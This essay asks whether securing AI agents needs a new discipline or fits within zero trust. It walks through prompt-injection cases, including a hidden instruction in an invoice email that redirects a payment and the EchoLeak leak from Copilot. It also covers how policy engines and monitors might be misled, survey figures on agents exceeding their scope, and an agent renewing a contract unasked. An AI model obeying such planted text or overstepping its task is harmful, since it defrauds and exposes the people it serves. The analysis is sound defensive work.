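# Is AI agent security a distinct discipline or an extension of zero trust?

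## What zero trust requires and how an AI agent differs from a user

Zero trust is a computer security model in which every request for access must pass a check against policy. No user, device or program gets access merely because of its place on a network or because it had access before. Companies and government agencies have moved towards the model since the 2010s, mostly with people, laptops and ordinary software services in mind. An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses and carries out actions through tools to reach a goal. It holds valid credentials, and text it reads while working can change which actions it chooses.

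Security specialists disagree about whether zero trust is enough for AI agents. Some hold that it already covers them. Others want a successor that authorises each action in its context, and a third group thinks agent security is a discipline of its own. Judging between these views requires knowing what zero trust demands, which is more specific than the slogans about it and in places much looser.

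### From least privilege to zero trust

The oldest part of zero trust is least privilege, the rule that each program or person should hold only the permissions its job needs. Saltzer (1973), in *The "Principle of Least Privilege" and Multics*, a memo on an early time-sharing operating system, credited the idea to David J. Edwards of the US National Security Agency. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, made it one of eight design principles. Another, complete mediation, calls for a check on every access to every object, and they advised being suspicious of any scheme that saves time by remembering the result of an earlier check. They also defined the principal as the entity to which a system grants authorisations and which it therefore holds accountable. In this field, a principal can be a person, a program or an agent.

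Corporate networks of the 1990s used a cruder design, in which a firewall separated the private network from the internet and everything inside was treated as safe. *The de-perimeterisation of information security* (Spencer and Pizio, 2023) traces opposition to this design to the Jericho Forum, which security chiefs at large corporations founded in 2003. Staff were working from elsewhere, business partners needed connections, and the boundary had more holes every year. The Forum's "commandments", issued in May 2007, required devices to be able to maintain their security policy on an untrusted network, and systems and data to be able to protect themselves. The group disbanded in October 2013, and Dobson and Hietala (2013), writing for The Open Group, an industry consortium, declared its mission accomplished.

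By then the idea was called zero trust. *No More Chewy Centers* (Kindervag, 2010), an analysis for the research firm Forrester, set out three concepts: secure access to every resource regardless of location, least privilege with strict access control, and inspection and logging of all traffic. Several of the cases it cites involve insiders with proper access. In one, a branch manager at a staffing company who was authorized to use the payroll system reactivated the records of more than a dozen former employees, arranged to have their wages paid and collected about $300,000 over three years.

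Two remarks in Kindervag's report are relevant to agents. He wrote that rather than trust users to do the right thing, "we verify that they are doing the right ...". This sounds like a promise to check users' conduct as well as their identity. But he also conceded that packets, the units in which data crosses a network, cannot reveal "the intentions or incentives of the entity generating the packets".

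Google applied the model on a large scale. *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* (Howard, 2026) dates the redesign of Google's network to 2010, after the Chinese government attack known as Operation Aurora. *BeyondCorp* (Ward and Beyer, 2014) describes the resulting system, which grants access based on the user's and the device's credentials and trusts a connection from the office no more than one from a coffee shop. The system authorises every request separately, checking that the user belongs to the right group, that the company manages the device, and that both have a sufficient trust level. A finance application might admit only employees in the finance operations group who are using managed non-engineering devices.

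### The seven tenets

The reference text came from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, as Special Publication 800-207. Rose, Borchert and colleagues (2020), in *Zero Trust Architecture*, define zero trust as a collection of ideas for making accurate, "least privilege per-request access decisions" on a network that the defender regards as already compromised. They then list seven tenets, which they call an ideal that a given organisation may not fully reach:

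1. All data sources and computing services count as resources.
2. The organisation secures all communication, wherever on the network it starts.
3. "Access to individual enterprise resources is granted on a per-session basis."
4. Dynamic policy determines access. It takes account of the observable state of the client identity, the application and the requesting device, "and may include other behavioral and environmental attributes".
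5. The organisation monitors and measures the integrity and security posture of all its own and associated assets.
6. Authentication (establishing who is asking) and authorisation (deciding what they may do) are dynamic, and the system enforces both strictly before it allows access.
7. The organisation collects as much information as it can about its assets, network and communications, and uses it to improve security.

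Later arguments depend on the wording of the third and fourth tenets. Under the definition, access decisions are made per request, but under the third tenet, access is granted per session, and a session can contain many requests. Rose and colleagues explain that the system evaluates trust in the requester before granting access, but that this "could mean only 'sometime recently' for this particular transaction". That is a version of the remembered check that Saltzer and Schroeder distrusted. The one firm limit in the explanation is that authorisation for one resource "will not automatically grant access to a different resource". The sixth tenet adds continual monitoring, with "possible reauthentication and reauthorization" during a session. Policy determines when these happen, and the suggested triggers include elapsed time, a request for a new resource, the modification of a resource and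 anomalous activity.

The fourth tenet's examples of behavioural attributes are "automated subject analytics, device analytics, and measured deviations from observed usage patterns". The list is open-ended, so someone who thinks zero trust covers agents can fairly add to it. The tenet also uses the word "may", which makes the whole category optional. Only the last example specifies a comparison, and it compares a subject's current behaviour with its past behaviour, rather than an action with the purpose for which someone requested it.

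### One request, from the question to the answer

In zero trust, a policy decision point decides whether to allow a request, and a policy enforcement point carries out the decision. NIST's model splits the decision point into a policy engine, which makes the decision, and a policy administrator, which acts on it.

Suppose a clerk opens the payment system from a company laptop. The enforcement point, which may be software on the laptop, a gateway in front of the payment system or both, intercepts the request and sends it to the policy administrator, which passes it to the policy engine. The engine runs what Rose and colleagues call a trust algorithm. Its inputs are the request, the record of who the clerk is and what she may do, the state of the laptop, the payment system's access requirements, and current threat intelligence. The engine grants or denies access and logs the decision. If it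 grants access, the administrator sets up the connection with a session key or similar credential. The enforcement point then lets the traffic through, and can cut the connection later if the session times out or an alert arrives.

A trust algorithm can be singular or contextual. A singular algorithm judges each request by itself, so it may miss an attack that stays within the subject's allowed role. A contextual algorithm also considers recent history. In NIST's example, it may send an alert when a personnel officer who normally opens 20 to 30 employee records a day suddenly requests more than 100. NIST prefers contextual algorithms but accepts that an organisation's infrastructure may not support them.

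Rose and colleagues also advise putting checks as close to each resource as possible. They compare the enforcement point to an airport checkpoint: everyone who gets past it is trusted equally in the boarding area, and the checkpoint can't control what happens there. NIST later worked with 24 collaborators to assemble 19 example zero trust builds using commercial products.

### How an agent works

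NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) defines an AI agent as one or more generative AI models combined with scaffolding. Scaffolding is the ordinary software around the model that gives it tools and so lets it act at its own discretion. A tool is any function the scaffolding can run for the model, such as a database search or a bank transfer.

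The system runs in a loop. Someone sets a goal, and the scaffolding passes it to the model as text, along with a list of the available tools. The model produces a tool call, a short structured message that names a tool and its inputs. The scaffolding runs the tool, adds the result to the text and passes it all back to the model, which produces the next call. This repeats until the model's output marks the task as finished or the scaffolding stops the loop.

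An email that the agent opens therefore becomes part of the same text as its goal. In prompt injection, an attacker exploits this by placing text in the agent's input that makes the agent follow the attacker's instructions. A later section explains why this works.

Four things set such a system apart from the users and services for which organisations wrote their access policies.

**An AI agent chooses its steps at run time.** A programmer fixes what an ordinary service does, so a security team can list the calls it should make. Nobody has such a list for an agent beforehand. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents on supercomputers, contrasts them with older workflow software that executes only steps declared in advance.

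**An agent acts on delegated authority.** On the systems that Li and colleagues describe, it inherits its authority over files, tools and network connections from the user who launches it. If a scientist has access to three projects, the agent gets access to all three, even if the task concerns only one.

**Many agents store notes between sessions.** An instruction that gets into the notes on Monday can influence an action on Thursday, even if Thursday's session began with valid authentication. Li and colleagues therefore assume that an attacker's hold on an agent can persist across sessions.

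**Agents are fast.** In *The Agent Identity Problem*, the security practitioner Valenzuela points out that human operators keep regular hours and have a rhythm to their work, while a service account usually has one function, one timing pattern and a small set of calls. Detection methods rely on those patterns. Agents fit neither and run continuously at machine speed, so a monthly review that would catch a dishonest clerk after a few bad payments could find hundreds made by an agent.

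Each of these traits is familiar on its own. Clerks improvise, and overnight batch jobs run quickly on delegated authority. AI agents are new to organisations because they combine a clerk's discretion with a batch job's speed while taking in text from strangers all day.

### The invoice agent

The running example is an AI agent in a company's accounts department. The agent reads suppliers' emails, matches invoices to orders, updates supplier records and may pay up to 10,000 euros per invoice without approval. An email arrives with an invoice for 8,400 euros for goods the company did order. White text on the white background, invisible to a person, contains an instruction to replace the supplier's bank account number with another before paying. The agent changes the record and pays the invoice, and the money goes to the attacker.

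Valenzuela demonstrates a closely related attack, in which an agent summarising a vendor's contract finds a hidden instruction to send its credentials to an outside address. The user receives a clean summary and the security team sees no alert.

If the company has enforcement points in front of both the supplier records and the payment system, the payment still passes their checks. The agent presents a valid credential, so authentication succeeds. Its software is the approved version, fully patched, and the company may have an attestation of this, which is a signed statement, often rooted in hardware, of what software or configuration is running. The connection is encrypted. The agent's role includes updating supplier records and paying invoices, and the 8,400 payment is below the 10,000 limit. Its session with the payment system opened at eight o'clock and has not expired. If policy demands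 fresh authorisation whenever a resource changes, the agent passes by presenting the same credential again.

Only behaviour is left to check. A singular trust algorithm approves the payment because it is permitted. A contextual algorithm probably approves it too, because the supplier is familiar and the amount and hour are normal. The only oddity is that the bank account changed a few minutes earlier. A company that had anticipated this fraud could write a rule to hold payments that follow such a change, which the fourth tenet allows. It could also have stopped this particular attack by denying the agent permission to edit bank details. Zero trust can therefore block the payment, but a company can follow all seven tenets and still let it out, because none of them requires comparing the payment with what the company wanted, which was to pay its supplier.

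Rose and colleagues anticipated part of this problem in 2020. They acknowledged that an attacker with valid credentials, or a malicious insider, may still reach whatever the account is allowed to reach. They also warned that an attacker might trick a software agent that helps administer network security "into performing some task on behalf of the attacker", but they offered no specific remedy. Li and colleagues argue that the defences in use on supercomputers check "identity, but not intent".

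### Proposed controls, and two questions about them

Three proposals for closing the gap recur in the debate. Intent verification means checking that a proposed action is not only permitted but also serves what the user or organisation asked for. Behavioural bounds are limits that software outside the model enforces on an agent's actions or sequences of actions, such as a two-day hold on payments to any newly changed account. Proof of action is a tamper-evident record of what an agent did, under whose authority and under which policy. It would not have stopped the payment, but it would help an auditor reconstruct it.

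Least privilege limits what an agent may access. Least agency extends this by also limiting what the agent may do on its own and how far it may go without a human.

People who argue about these proposals often conflate two questions. The first is whether agents need controls that existing zero-trust deployments lack. This is an engineering question, and checking which fraudulent payments get through helps answer it. The second is whether such controls amount to a new discipline, with its own theory of how systems fail and specialists trained differently from other security staff.

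There is evidence of new controls for AI agents, but it leaves open who should own them. Howard calls least agency the "one genuinely new wrinkle" but denies that it breaks with zero trust. Li and colleagues describe their monitoring method as fundamentally new, yet present it as an extension of zero-trust principles from identity to behaviour. NIST reports that some organisations protect agents with least privilege and zero trust, and that others use "novel approaches", such as an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the sources of instructions that a model should obey.

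Information security has gone through large changes before without splitting into separate disciplines. Spencer and Pizio regard the abandonment of the perimeter as a radical rethinking of what security means, yet the people who carried it out still called their field information security. Anyone who argues for a separate discipline therefore has to show more than a missing rule about bank accounts. They need to identify a kind of failure that the field's existing concepts cannot analyse, or expertise that its practitioners could not reasonably be expected to acquire.

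## The case that zero trust already covers agents

People who think zero trust already covers AI agents argue that an agent must request access to read a file or send money, just as a clerk must, and that a policy decision point can refuse either request. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, puts this most bluntly in *Agentic AI and Zero Trust* (2025): "an Agent is just another principal", an old identity "wearing a new hat".

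The Alliance's example is an agent that books travel for an executive who flies only Delta and stays only at Marriott hotels. A policy for it specifies a principal (the agent), an action, resources (the booking systems) and conditions (dates, budget, approval and the executive's preferences). If something the agent reads leads it to request a room with another chain, the decision point denies the request without having to examine what the agent read.

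The strength of this position is that an access rule can stop an attack without recognizing it. If the invoice agent may pay only the bank account that was on file when the company approved the order, the 8,400 euros stay in the company's account, whether the attacker uses white text on a white background or a trick nobody has thought of yet.

The NIST standard also supports this view more than its critics tend to acknowledge. Rose and colleagues include "applications and other non-human entities" among the subjects whose requests a system must evaluate. They call for the least privileges "needed to complete the task", which are narrower than a role's privileges. They also describe zero trust as "a set of guiding principles" rather than a single architecture, so a company can redesign its checks for agents without abandoning zero trust.

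### Howard, Connelly and least agency

Rick Howard, who published a book on the first principles of cybersecurity in 2023, argues in *Zero Trust, Zero Citations* that a strategy built from first principles "absorbs new technology; it doesn't get replaced by ...". The reason for withholding trust is that an attacker can use any access the owner grants beyond what the job needs. That reason isn't specific to people or laptops, so a new technology can change which tactics work without changing the reason for them.

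Sean Connelly, a co-author of the NIST standard, agrees with Howard. According to Howard, Connelly wrote in a LinkedIn essay that agents are the next problem for zero trust and that the basic tactics still apply: verifying every identity and credential, confirming that each action is legitimate, and never assuming trust. Howard treats all of this as least privilege. But "legitimate" is ambiguous. If Connelly means permitted, the invoice agent's payment still goes through. If he means legitimate in the full sense, he has made intent verification part of zero trust, and someone still has to show how to do it.

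Howard concedes only one new element, least agency, which is promoted by the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes security guidance. He sees least agency as a merger of privileged identity management and privileged access management, two existing practices that companies use to control their system administrators. He thinks the merger makes sense because agents switch quickly between an employee's tasks and an administrator's.

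Chris Hughes, who writes the newsletter Resilient Cyber, describes a case where least privilege alone is not enough. An agent needs permission to read the customer database and to send email for its job. An injected instruction can then make it email the customer records to a stranger. Least agency would narrow the agent's tools, for instance by replacing open access to the database with a form that accepts only certain queries. It would also require human approval for some actions.

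Narrowing a tool is plainly least privilege at a finer grain. Human approval follows a different but also old principle, Saltzer and Schroeder's separation of privilege, which holds that a lock with two keys is safer than a lock with one. It leaves the permission as large as before but requires a second person's consent. So Howard is right that least agency doesn't break with the tradition, though half of it comes from a different principle than the one he names.

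### Anthropic's guide and the "impossible or tedious" test

Howard was responding to *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic calls zero trust "a proven foundation" but adds that its principles "need new shape for agentic systems". It recommends cryptographic identities for agents, permissions scoped to each task, protection for agents' memory, and defensive operations as fast as automated attackers. It also concedes that traditional access controls "won't prevent agents from misusing legitimate permissions".

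The guide covers five main threats: prompt injection; tool poisoning, in which an attacker tampers with a tool or its description so that the model misuses it; abuse of identities and privileges; false or hostile text planted in an agent's memory; and supply-chain attacks through third-party components.

Anthropic sets controls against these threats in three tiers. Its web announcement calls them Foundation, Advanced and Optimized. Pomerium, which sells access software, lists them as Foundation, Enterprise and Advanced in its walk-through, *Understanding Anthropic's Zero Trust for AI Agents Guide* (2026), and other summaries use the same names as Pomerium. The table follows Pomerium.

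| Control | Foundation | Enterprise | Advanced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Cryptographic ID, short-lived tokens | Certificates; both ends of a connection prove who they are | Credentials bound to hardware, with attestation |
| Permissions | Fixed roles; everything else denied | Rules that weigh time, data sensitivity and other context | A new decision at every action |
| Isolation | Services accept only callers their policy names | A sandbox for each agent | Confidential computing, which protects data even while in use |
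| Monitoring | Alerts at set thresholds | Learned baselines, automatic containment | Machine-learning analysis, automated response |

Anthropic expects each tier to move down one level as attackers improve. The guide also has an eight-phase workflow, which SuanNi's *Zero Trust for AI Agents* sets out in order. A company first agrees on its requirements, then checks its suppliers and components, then defines what the agent may do and when it must escalate. The next four phases defend against prompt injection and protect tools, credentials and memory. In the last phase, the company measures how long threats go unnoticed and how many alerts are investigated.

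Throughout the guide, controls are judged by whether they make an attack impossible or just tedious. *Anthropic’s Zero Trust Framework for AI Agents*, a summary by the compliance vendor Sprinto, sorts the usual controls by this test. Hardware-bound credentials, expiring tokens and the absence of a network path pass, while rate limits, unusual network ports and texted login codes fail. The reasoning is that tedious steps wear out a human attacker, but software can make 10,000 attempts almost as easily as ten.

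Howard considers this test the most useful thing in the document but doubts that it is entirely true. Attackers pay for computation too, and he keeps running into usage limits in his own experiments. The available figures are mixed. Pensar, a security vendor, estimated that an attack on a simulated corporate network by an Anthropic model cost $3,500 to $5,000 per attempt. Three in ten attempts succeeded, so each success cost roughly $12,000 to $17,000. Vauda, in *Failure got cheap*, describes a search for software bugs in which 1,000 attempts cost less than $20,000, or about $20 each, and found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years. Friction may still deter someone who has to break through a whole network for a modest prize, but it does little against the invoice fraud, which requires only one email.

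A larger limitation of the test is that a control can pass it by making one attack impossible and still do nothing about another. An expiring token passes because a stolen token soon becomes useless, but nobody stole the invoice agent's token, and the agent itself presents a fresh one on the attacker's behalf. A cap on the number of payments per hour fails the test because it doesn't block the attack. It does limit the loss once an agent has gone wrong, so a company that used the test to discard every rate limit would be worse off. SuanNi's summary of least agency includes limits on frequency.

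Howard is much harder on the guide's scholarship. It has no named authors and no references, so he calls it "a commercial". It traces zero trust to a 1994 doctoral thesis by Stephen Paul Marsh and then jumps to the NIST standard of 2020, leaving out Saltzer and Schroeder, the Jericho Forum, Kindervag and Google. It also claims that all US federal agencies must adopt zero trust by 2027. But according to Howard, civilian agencies had initial objectives for 2024, while the Department of Defense must complete 91 specified activities by 2027 and has further objectives for 2032.

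None of this affects whether the controls work, and Howard himself calls the security content competent. But his complaint about missing credits supports his main argument, because if a control has an earlier author, the field already had it. Rosenquist, in *Anthropic AI Security Framework is a Start but Fails to Deliver*, also finds nothing new in the guide, only methods designed for "slower, less complex, and more predictable systems", but he draws the opposite conclusion.

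### The pillars and the tenets, applied to agents

The most detailed attempt to fit agents into zero trust is *Agentic Zero Trust* (Cunningham, 2026), a paper published by the security vendor Cequence. The paper uses the five pillars of zero trust defined by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA).

The identity pillar gives each agent its own cryptographic identity and a token that shows who delegated the work to it. The device pillar has to cover more, because an agent's "device" includes the model's weights and the descriptions of its tools. Cunningham wants a segmented network and a gateway that checks all traffic between agents and tools. His application pillar limits an agent's behaviour while it runs, and his data pillar requires logs that nobody can alter and access rules that depend on context.

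Cunningham only partly agrees that zero trust already covers agents. He calls it "necessary but insufficient" and adds a layer called behavioural identity, which continuously checks what an agent does against a declared description of its job. Cequence (2026) tells its customers that the zero trust philosophy "remains exactly the same", whereas Cunningham writes that the transition "is not incremental".

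The seven tenets give a closer fit than the pillars, and they show where deployed systems fall short.

1. Every service is a resource. An agent's tools, its stored notes and the other agents it calls therefore all need protection. Cunningham cites a Trend Micro finding of 492 tool servers open to the internet with no authentication whatever. They used the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to tools.

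2. The organisation secures all communication. For agents, this includes the messages they send one another, and Cunningham writes that they routinely accept instructions without proof of the sender's authority. SecurityScorecard found 135,000 copies of OpenClaw, an agent that people install on their own machines, exposed to the internet with insecure default settings.

3. Access is per session and fits the task. The invoice agent should get a credential for today's approved invoices that expires when it has paid them. Practice looks a good deal looser. NHI Mgmt Group reports a survey in which 80% of organisations said that their agents had acted beyond their intended scope, and 39% said that agents had entered systems without authorisation.

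4. Policy is dynamic. An agent that has just opened a stranger's email is a riskier requester than it was a minute earlier, and a good policy would take that into account. In the EchoLeak attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, which Cunningham describes, an outsider's email carried hidden instructions that made the assistant leak emails, files and chats without any action by the user. Whether Copilot violated this tenet is debatable, because NIST made behavioural attributes optional.

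5. The organisation monitors the integrity of its assets. Here the assets include add-ons and tool descriptions, where an attack may consist of one extra sentence that no virus scanner will notice. Investigators confirmed 1,184 malicious add-ons in ClawHub, OpenClaw's public registry, about one package in five at the peak.

6. Authentication and authorisation come before access. Software often proves its identity with nothing more than an API key, a password for programs, as SecurityWeek pointed out in its coverage of the NIST standard. Anthropic now treats even regularly changed keys as a known gap, according to Pomerium. Yet it reserves authorisation at every action for its highest tier, although NIST's definition already spoke of per-request decisions in 2020.

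7. The organisation collects information and learns from it. For an agent, this means recording its tool calls and the text that led to them. By a figure that TechFinitive's *Zero Trust meets AI* cites, only 21% of organisations can see everything their agents access.

Most of these are failures to apply zero trust at all. An unauthenticated server breaks rules that predate AI agents, and fixing it requires no new theory. Hughes writes that most organisations are still somewhere between the two lowest of CISA's four maturity stages, even for human users. This partly supports Howard's side, since much of the danger people blame on agents comes from unfinished zero trust work, but it doesn't show that finishing the work would be enough. EchoLeak and the invoice payment are the worrying cases because the agent had permission for what it did.

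### Whether the claim could turn out false

Zscaler, a large zero-trust vendor, illustrates the main problem with this position. It writes that zero trust for agents is "not a new doctrine", then says in the next heading that access control "must evolve into action control". Its chief executive, Jay Chaudhry, promises to secure agents with "similar technology and some additions". If every addition counts as zero trust as soon as somebody needs it, the claim that zero trust covers agents is true by definition and gives buyers no information.

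Defenders can reply that zero trust is a strategy, and that the architecture for carrying it out can change a great deal while the strategy stays the same. Rose and colleagues make this distinction themselves, describing an architecture as the plan an organisation draws up after adopting zero trust as its strategy. Breaking Defense's *Agentic AI turning Zero Trust cybersecurity ‘on its head’* (2026) reports that agents led officials in the US defence and intelligence agencies to begin rethinking how to implement zero trust. One proposal was a digital birth certificate for each agent, which is an identity check and fits the sixth tenet.

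The reply is sound, but a strategy that fits every plan may give very little guidance about which plan to choose. To make a definite claim, its defenders have to name results that would prove them wrong, and they could name at least two.

One finding that would count against this case is that organisations can't use agents safely without relying on the model's own judgement, which under zero trust they shouldn't do. Suppose external checks kept failing, and the defence that worked was a model trained well enough to ignore hostile instructions. Zero trust would then have been wrong about something central, and it would be unfair to defend it by relabelling the trained model as another zero-trust control.

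The other would come from a fair trial, in which a competent team writes its policy before the agent starts work and attackers then target the agent. The policy has to come first because after any fraud someone can write the rule that would have stopped it, as with the hold on newly changed bank accounts. If many harmful actions still got through, or the policy blocked so much that the agent became useless, the position would have failed in practice, even if it held in principle. Howard offers no such trial, and his argument from first principles can't replace one.

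In *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), OpenAI broadly supports this view. It tells security leaders that the underlying concepts "should be familiar", though it adds that many existing frameworks are being extended for agents. But an example in the paper suggests where the difficulty would lie. An agent that processes invoices finds that a subscription to document-signing software is about to lapse, and tries to renew it so that its work can continue. The vendor may be approved and the amount within the limit, and no attacker is involved, but the agent is about to commit the company to a contract that nobody asked for.

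OpenAI's remedy is to limit the agent's authority to the task and require independent approval for any new commitment. A decision point can enforce both if someone has translated an instruction like "process the approved invoices" into conditions that software can check. The travelling executive's preferences were easy to translate because they were a short list of companies. Most instructions to agents are less specific, and a policy engine can't block a renewal as outside the task until someone has defined the task's limits.

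## The case for authorising each action in context

Someone has to define the limits of an agent's task for a policy engine, but a large company has far too many tasks to write a policy for each. *Beyond Zero* (Valente and Zalewski, 2026) proposes that an AI system infer many of these limits from the company's own records, and that software then check every action against them. Valente and Zalewski both worked in security at Alphabet, Google's parent company, when they wrote the paper.

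Advocates of authorising each action in context keep zero trust as the foundation, but they think its usual unit of trust, the application, is too large. *The two speeds of AI agent runtime security*, an article from the security vendor Arcjet, gives the example of a manufacturer whose agent reads invoices and starts payments. Permission to use the company's business software lets the agent look up a supplier, change the supplier's bank details and release a payment, although these actions carry very different risks.

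### What BeyondCorp assumed

Valente and Zalewski think three assumptions behind BeyondCorp, Google's earlier zero trust system, no longer hold: that whoever asks for access is human, that actions happen at human speed, and that the application is the right place to draw the trust boundary.

Agents break the assumption about people because they often receive all of a user's permissions, which may already be more than the user needs. They also break the assumption about speed, because reviewing logs after an agent has acted is too late. Valente and Zalewski write that authorising tens of millions of concurrent machine actions per second is straining Google's older infrastructure.

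The claim about applications needs some qualifying. *BeyondCorp Part III* (Cittadini, Spear and colleagues, 2016) describes a central proxy that enforced broad rules, such as which vendors could open which web application. The application behind the proxy decided finer questions, such as whether a particular user could modify a particular record. The paper recommends this combination, and Google (2019) encouraged its service teams to write the finer checks.

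Google had checks on individual actions years before it had agents, but each team wrote its own. Beyond Zero would apply the same policies to a document whether a person opens it in a browser or an agent fetches it through an API, and would base every decision on the same information about the user and the data.

### The four components

The autonomous governance component builds an "Enterprise Security World Model". An AI system reads personnel records, organisation charts and project data, and turns them into facts that a policy can use. It records each person's job and team, which human controls each agent, how sensitive each piece of data is, what people are working on and how they usually work. For example, it might record that an employee's current assignment requires data about customers A, B and C only.

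The system has to prepare most of this in advance, because it would be too slow to have a language model study the organisation chart every time someone opens a file. BeyondCorp did the same on a smaller scale. *BeyondCorp: Design to Deployment at Google* (Osborn, McWilliams and colleagues, 2016) describes software that worked out each device's level of trust beforehand, so that the gateways had little left to compute.

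To track what people and agents are doing, event intake collects server logs, signals from employees' machines, and agents' prompts, plans and tool calls. A fast cache holds the data the system needs for immediate decisions, and a larger store keeps the rest for slower analysis.

The reasoning engine then allows an action, denies it or issues a challenge. It makes fast decisions using detailed rules, such as one that blocks a support worker who opens a VIP customer's data. Slower analysis looks for patterns, such as a user opening 500% more files than their peers. The results become attributes used in later decisions, including those in other applications.

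The challenge infrastructure handles the uncertain cases. A challenge requires more evidence, which may be a written reason, touching a physical security key, a manager's approval or a selfie. A containment withdraws some or all of a user's access. Sometimes only the security team can lift it, perhaps after interviewing the user and their manager.

### The floor and the layer above it

Valente and Zalewski call the fixed policies the "floor" and the dynamic reasoning the "ceiling". The floor guarantees basic security and compliance regardless of the engine's output, and the ceiling adds challenges when an action is risky or unusual. They kept the floor because a fully dynamic system would be hard to verify.

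This division partly answers the complaint of a commenter on the forum Hacker News, quoted in InfoQ's *Beyond Zero* (2026), that non-deterministic access controls are "a terrible idea". If the engine can only add obstacles, its mistakes will annoy staff or miss attacks that the fixed rules would have missed anyway, but they won't allow anything the rules forbid.

Valente and Zalewski depart from that condition when they imagine that a mature engine could also waive checks, such as the security key touch for someone in their usual place at their usual hour. The fixed rules also rely on attributes that the AI system writes, so a rule protecting highly confidential documents won't protect one that the system has mislabelled as routine.

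### SalesGenie

The paper's main example is an imaginary agent called SalesGenie, which has permission to read sales reports. After an employee prompts it, the agent tries to query a highly sensitive strategic planning document in Google Drive.

The BeyondCorp check looks at identities and machines. It lets the query through because the agent and the employee both have valid certificates and may both read sales reports. This is a little surprising, since a planning document isn't a sales report. The example works only if the document's own sharing settings also give them access. If the company had restricted the file to its strategy and finance teams, those settings would have kept SalesGenie out without any AI.

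Still, companies often fail to restrict files. In *What's Already in the Room*, an analysis by the security vendor Material Security, Regalado (2026) examined one organisation's Google Workspace and found that in every month of the data, users shared more files publicly than they restricted.

The Beyond Zero check uses more information. The employee works only on financial services accounts in the Northeast and has a raised risk score because of recent attempts to open material unrelated to that work. The document is in the highest confidentiality class because it could be useful for insider trading, and normally only the strategy and finance teams open it. A policy requires a valid work assignment to open anything in that class.

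The employee has no such assignment, so the engine issues two challenges. The employee must confirm that they meant the agent to open the document, then get approval from the team that owns it. Meanwhile, a slower analysis may go through the employee's recent activity and find signs of an attempt to take data out of the company. In the example, the employee fails the challenges and the system contains them. Valente and Zalewski expect software to make the vast majority of these decisions, with only a tiny percentage going to human reviewers.

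A fixed rule about work assignments decides the case, and the AI system mainly supplies the facts the rule needs. Nobody has to infer what SalesGenie was trying to do, which would be much harder. The example is more convincing than some of the paper's language about "intent", because a company can test a rule about assignments before relying on it.

If a planted instruction had led SalesGenie to seek the document, an innocent employee would truthfully answer no to the first challenge. Valente and Zalewski don't explain how the system would then distinguish the victim of an attack from a thief who denies everything.

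The invoice agent is a harder case than SalesGenie because paying suppliers is its assignment. Beyond Zero considers what happens before and after each action, so the engine might detect that the agent changed the bank account minutes before the payment, and issue a challenge. But it isn't obvious who should answer the challenge. Arcjet points out that an invoice agent working from a shared mailbox may have no particular person behind each message. The company would have to appoint someone to answer, and that person would have to phone the supplier, since the invoice itself looks fine.

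### Errors and manipulation

Valente and Zalewski report no error rates, latencies or results from attacks. Their few figures concern load and are hard to reconcile. In the abstract, they promise a system that can handle thousands of decisions per second, but in the main text they say that Google already needs to authorise tens of millions of actions per second.

*Going Beyond Zero* (Adkins and Ramamoorthy, 2026), Google's July announcement of the model, says that early prototypes and deployments are improving the detection of access abuse, but it gives no numbers. Adkins and Ramamoorthy promise further papers with data from the implementation, though InfoQ reported in September that Google had set no dates for them. InfoQ also quoted Kane Narraway, a security manager at the design software company Canva, who likes the goals but calls the paper "aspirational" because Google hasn't built all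 the components.

The missing error rates matter at this scale. If a company's agents take ten million actions a day and the engine wrongly challenges one in a thousand, staff would face 10,000 needless challenges a day. In *The Agent Access Model*, a proposal from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, Silverlock recalls that Windows once asked users to confirm so many actions that they stopped reading the prompts. Tuning the engine to challenge less often would avoid this but let more attacks through. Without error rates, nobody outside Google can tell whether any setting avoids both problems.

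An attacker may also try to influence the engine. Beyond Zero reads agents' prompts and plans to judge whether an action fits the user's wishes, and Silverlock warns that an attacker can shape such a signal with the same text that misleads the agent. Written justifications are also vulnerable. Valente and Zalewski suggest that software could compare an employee's stated reason with the document's contents, but a hijacked agent could write a plausible reason if the system let it provide one.

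A less obvious problem is that the engine learns what is normal from past behaviour, which may already be bad. In the environment Regalado studied, an integration connected to OpenAI had downloaded one compensation spreadsheet 632,730 times through 15 employees' accounts. Regalado uses this to argue that Beyond Zero doesn't deal with data that is already overexposed. That seems too strong, because Beyond Zero could check each download. But an engine that compared the integration with its own history would not see another download as unusual.

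Google has put a narrower version of the idea into a product. Google Cloud's *Semantic governance overview* describes a gateway that intercepts each tool call an agent proposes. A language model acts as the policy decision point, comparing the call with the user's request and with rules written in plain English by the company deploying the agent. A call must pass both checks, and ordinary access controls still apply.

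Pogorelec (2026), in *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call*, reports that the product was still in preview in November. Deepti Sehrawat, a Google engineer on the product, warned that verdicts "may vary" because they come from a language model, and advised customers to review them in a trial mode before letting them block anything. The language model also has far less information than Beyond Zero's engine would. It works from the conversation, the agent's instructions and the company's policies, so if a rule depends on the date of an earnings release, someone has to put that date in the agent's instructions.

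### The price in staff monitoring

Beyond Zero gets the context that makes it attractive by monitoring employees closely. Its data sources include personnel records, browser state, running programs and files on employees' own machines. The system also compares employees with their peers and keeps risk scores on them.

In one of the paper's examples, a "suddenly foolish administrator" logs into a service while looking up basic questions about it in another window. The system treats the searches as a sign that someone else may be using the account. When the administrator then starts a rapid series of risky operations, the system stops them and requires a security key touch.

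Such monitoring can catch intruders. In another of the paper's examples, a criminal buys a contractor's stolen credentials and is detected after opening files unrelated to the contractor's work. But honest administrators look up basic questions too, and the example requires the company to record their searches. Silverlock argues that companies can keep useful logs of agent activity without capturing all prompts and reasoning, and that they should limit who can read the logs and how long they keep them. Valente and Zalewski offer no comparable limits for the much larger body of data they want to collect.

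The data will also contain mistakes. BeyondCorp needed only an accurate list of devices, but Osborn and colleagues report that typing errors and mixed-up identifiers still caused devices to lose access. They add that the reasons for refusals became less obvious over time. Records of who is working on what go out of date much faster than records of laptops, so an employee who changes teams may look like an intruder until somebody updates the project database.

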